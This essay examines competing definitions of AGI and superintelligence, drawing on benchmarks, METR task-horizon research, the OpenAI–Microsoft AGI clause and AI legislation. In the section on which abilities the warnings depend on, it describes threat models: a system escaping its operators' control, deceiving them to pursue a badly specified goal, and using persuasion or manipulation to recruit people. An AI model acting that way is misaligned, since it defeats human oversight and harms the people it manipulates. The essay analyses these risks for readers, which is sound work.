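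- The Coffee Test, suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- The Employment Test, from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, asks a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay.
- Marcus and Brundage's list asks for at least eight of its ten tasks, as strong evidence of generality.

Fluency is most of what a machine needs to pass the imitation game, but it hardly helps with the coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. A model could therefore easily pass one famous test of general intelligence and be unable even to attempt another.

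AGI Society could cite Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test it had only evidence from earlier GPT models. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. He also expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot.

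One of the society's observations applies to many claims about AGI. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. The society notes that the proof was still open to independent scrutiny. Even if it is correct, Astra did not find it. General intelligence is supposed to belong to a single system, but a company could easily seem to have such a system by listing the best results of several.

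### How current models do at work

If the charter sets the standard, evidence about jobs is the most relevant. AGI Society reports that Astra's scores on practical tasks range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

These scores show how well Astra did on each test, but the charter's threshold depends on whether it outperforms people. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would beat skilled workers if they scored 35%, but it would be poor if they scored 95%. Without human scores for comparison, a benchmark cannot show whether a model has reached OpenAI's threshold or one of DeepMind's levels.

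The research organization Epoch AI made such a comparison with newer models, using tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of overall capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and it may expect more of its staff than most offices do. But the models didn't match Epoch's employees, and the charter would require them to outperform those employees.

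METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it, which serves as a measure of its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

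The best model's 50% horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to the 27 hours METR reported in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

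A 50% success rate is more useful when someone can recognize a success. If tests can show whether a program works, an employer can let the model try three times and use a version that passes. With independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But if the task is to choose next year's research topic, three attempts produce three proposals, and someone with good judgment still has to pick one.

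METR also tested judgment directly, and the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

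This evidence makes it unlikely that current models meet the charter's definition. They outperform people at a growing share of programming and other checkable work, and perhaps at a growing share of all work, measured by value. But most jobs also require judgment and months-long commitments like those Luna and Mona had trouble keeping. Whether current models qualify as Competent AGI is less clear. Astra and its successors probably match the median skilled adult on most tasks that can be assigned in writing and checked within a few days, but nobody has tested them on a broad enough sample to show that they do so on most cognitive tasks.

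### Superhuman and superintelligent

I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far outdoes people at every intellectual activity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Unlike Good, Bostrom allows a few exceptions, but both require the machine to be far better than people at almost everything.

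Morris and colleagues' version of ASI is slightly easier to reach, because it requires a system to outperform every human on a wide range of tasks but sets no margin. They add that such a system might do things no human can, such as communicating with animals by analyzing their sounds and body language.

A pocket calculator shows why breadth has to be part of the definition. It can multiply two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any living person, so if being superhuman at one thing were enough for superintelligence, the world would have had superintelligence since the 1970s. Musser calls calculators superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues don't count calculator software as AI at all. Fletcher and Khan make the same point about breadth with Google's search engine, which has been better than any single person at finding facts for at least a decade, although nobody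 has called it AGI.

Hargadon could correctly reply that social coordination is much broader than arithmetic. A diplomat who negotiates a fishing treaty has to understand the other side's politics, the fish and the wording of the law. But breadth is a matter of degree, and Good's and Bostrom's definitions also cover physics, medicine, engineering and everything else people do with their minds. Even if social mastery brought all these abilities with it, the machine would be superintelligent because it had all of them. Without them, it would be a specialist like AlphaFold, but in a wider field.

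In a 1998 paper, Bostrom described a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Of these three, Hargadon's definition keeps only social skills.

### What Hargadon's claim would mean if it were true

Suppose Hargadon is right about the facts, and language models coordinate people far better than anyone alive. Two countries that share a river have quarreled for decades over who may build a dam. A model talks to both governments, finds out what each can accept, and gets them to sign an agreement that every human mediator had failed to reach. It then settles a railway strike and reconciles a divided church. Such a model would be one of the most important inventions in history, and it would be fair to call it superhuman.

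A machine that succeeded as a mediator would still differ from what AI companies and regulators usually mean by superintelligence. Someone who hears that superintelligence has arrived expects the machine to cure diseases, design better computers and improve itself, and the mediator may be able to do none of this. If we use the same word for both, people can't tell which kind of machine is meant, and they need to know that to predict what it will do next.

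The evidence doesn't support even the narrower claim. Language models have out-persuaded champion debaters in typed conversations, but nobody has shown that they are better than people at getting parties with conflicting aims to agree. Agents running shops have also forgotten their own rules. "Superhuman at persuading strangers in text" describes the results accurately and needs no new definition of intelligence.

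Others besides Hargadon treat AGI and ASI as the same thing. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean what he would call ASI, or to mean that a machine is conscious. Goertzel and other early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to ASI because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. But they thought of ASI as a later stage, so a machine could be as general as people without being better than them.

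### Which abilities the warnings depend on

Good's best-known argument starts from his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can also design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, so Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on the machine being good at research and engineering, and would still work if the machine spoke poorly.

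Later warnings also concern planning and autonomy. To escape its operators' control, a system would have to pursue a goal for a long time, foresee their attempts to stop it and act without waiting for instructions. Morris and colleagues think concerns about existential risk are most likely to arise at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a goal they specified badly. They also rate autonomy separately from ability, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as an adviser. They associate full autonomy with the risks that a system will pursue the wrong aims and that power will become concentrated.

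People who worry about superintelligence therefore watch AI's contribution to AI research more closely than its conversation. OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was already affecting that pace at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. "RSI" in the title means recursive self-improvement, the process Good described. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away.

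That forecast is much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The models' failure to design a useful evaluation also suggests that they still depend on people to decide what is worth investigating. But if the forecast proves right, it will be because of the models' research ability.

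Fluency and social skill raise different worries. A persuasive system can change someone's vote or talk a lonely man into spending his savings, and people may come to rely on it for company or advice. Morris and colleagues list over-trust and targeted manipulation among the risks when people use AI as a consultant, and one-sided emotional attachment among the risks when they use it as a collaborator. They thought Emerging AGI, the level of the 2023 chatbots, could already make both uses possible. These dangers can arise before superintelligence, and someone who rejects Hargadon's definition has just as much reason to worry about them.

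Social ability can also make the more extreme dangers worse. Bostrom lists six abilities that would make a superintelligence powerful: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. A machine without a body needs people to carry out parts of its plan, and persuasion is one way to recruit them. If the machine can persuade people but cannot plan, it has nothing to recruit them for, although a human with a plan could use it.

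Calling today's models superintelligent could therefore mislead people. Those who have heard that superintelligence might destroy humanity may panic when told it is already here. Others may see that life goes on much as before and conclude that the warnings were foolish. Both groups would be drawing conclusions about planning, autonomy and research from a claim about conversation.

### The AGI clause

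For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft in return for capital (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is easier to measure, but it doesn't track intelligence, because profits also depend on how many businesses need a system and whether OpenAI charges for it. Fletcher and Khan add that even the profit test is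 unclear, because someone has to decide which profits the AI generated.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again to require a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or until 2030, whichever came first.

Under the clause, OpenAI stood to gain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft stood to lose by agreeing. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold changes companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness about what a model can do. Under Hargadon's definition, OpenAI could have declared AGI as soon as its models talked well enough. Elon Musk similarly claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already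 a form of AGI.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stopped making their agreement depend on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive license through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Huang's declaration five months later that AGI had arrived did not change Microsoft's rights.

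One promise that mentions AGI remains in the charter. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If AGI already exists, as Hargadon and Huang both say, nobody can come close to building it first, so the promise has no further use. If AGI requires machines to outperform people at most paid work, the promise may matter very soon. OpenAI now seems to put less weight on the term. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in 2026 are less about a future AGI and more about present concerns such as power.

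### What laws use instead

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses one if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

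Computing power and revenue are crude measures of danger. A more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and a company with little revenue can build a harmful model. But a developer can estimate both figures before releasing a model, and a court can check them without deciding what intelligence is.

A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that performs at or above the human level in most domains, can operate autonomously for long periods, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. But the duty to submit a system for government evaluation depends on the computing power used to train it. A model that was superintelligent only in Hargadon's sense would not meet the bill's definition, but its developer would still have to submit it if the training run was large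 enough.
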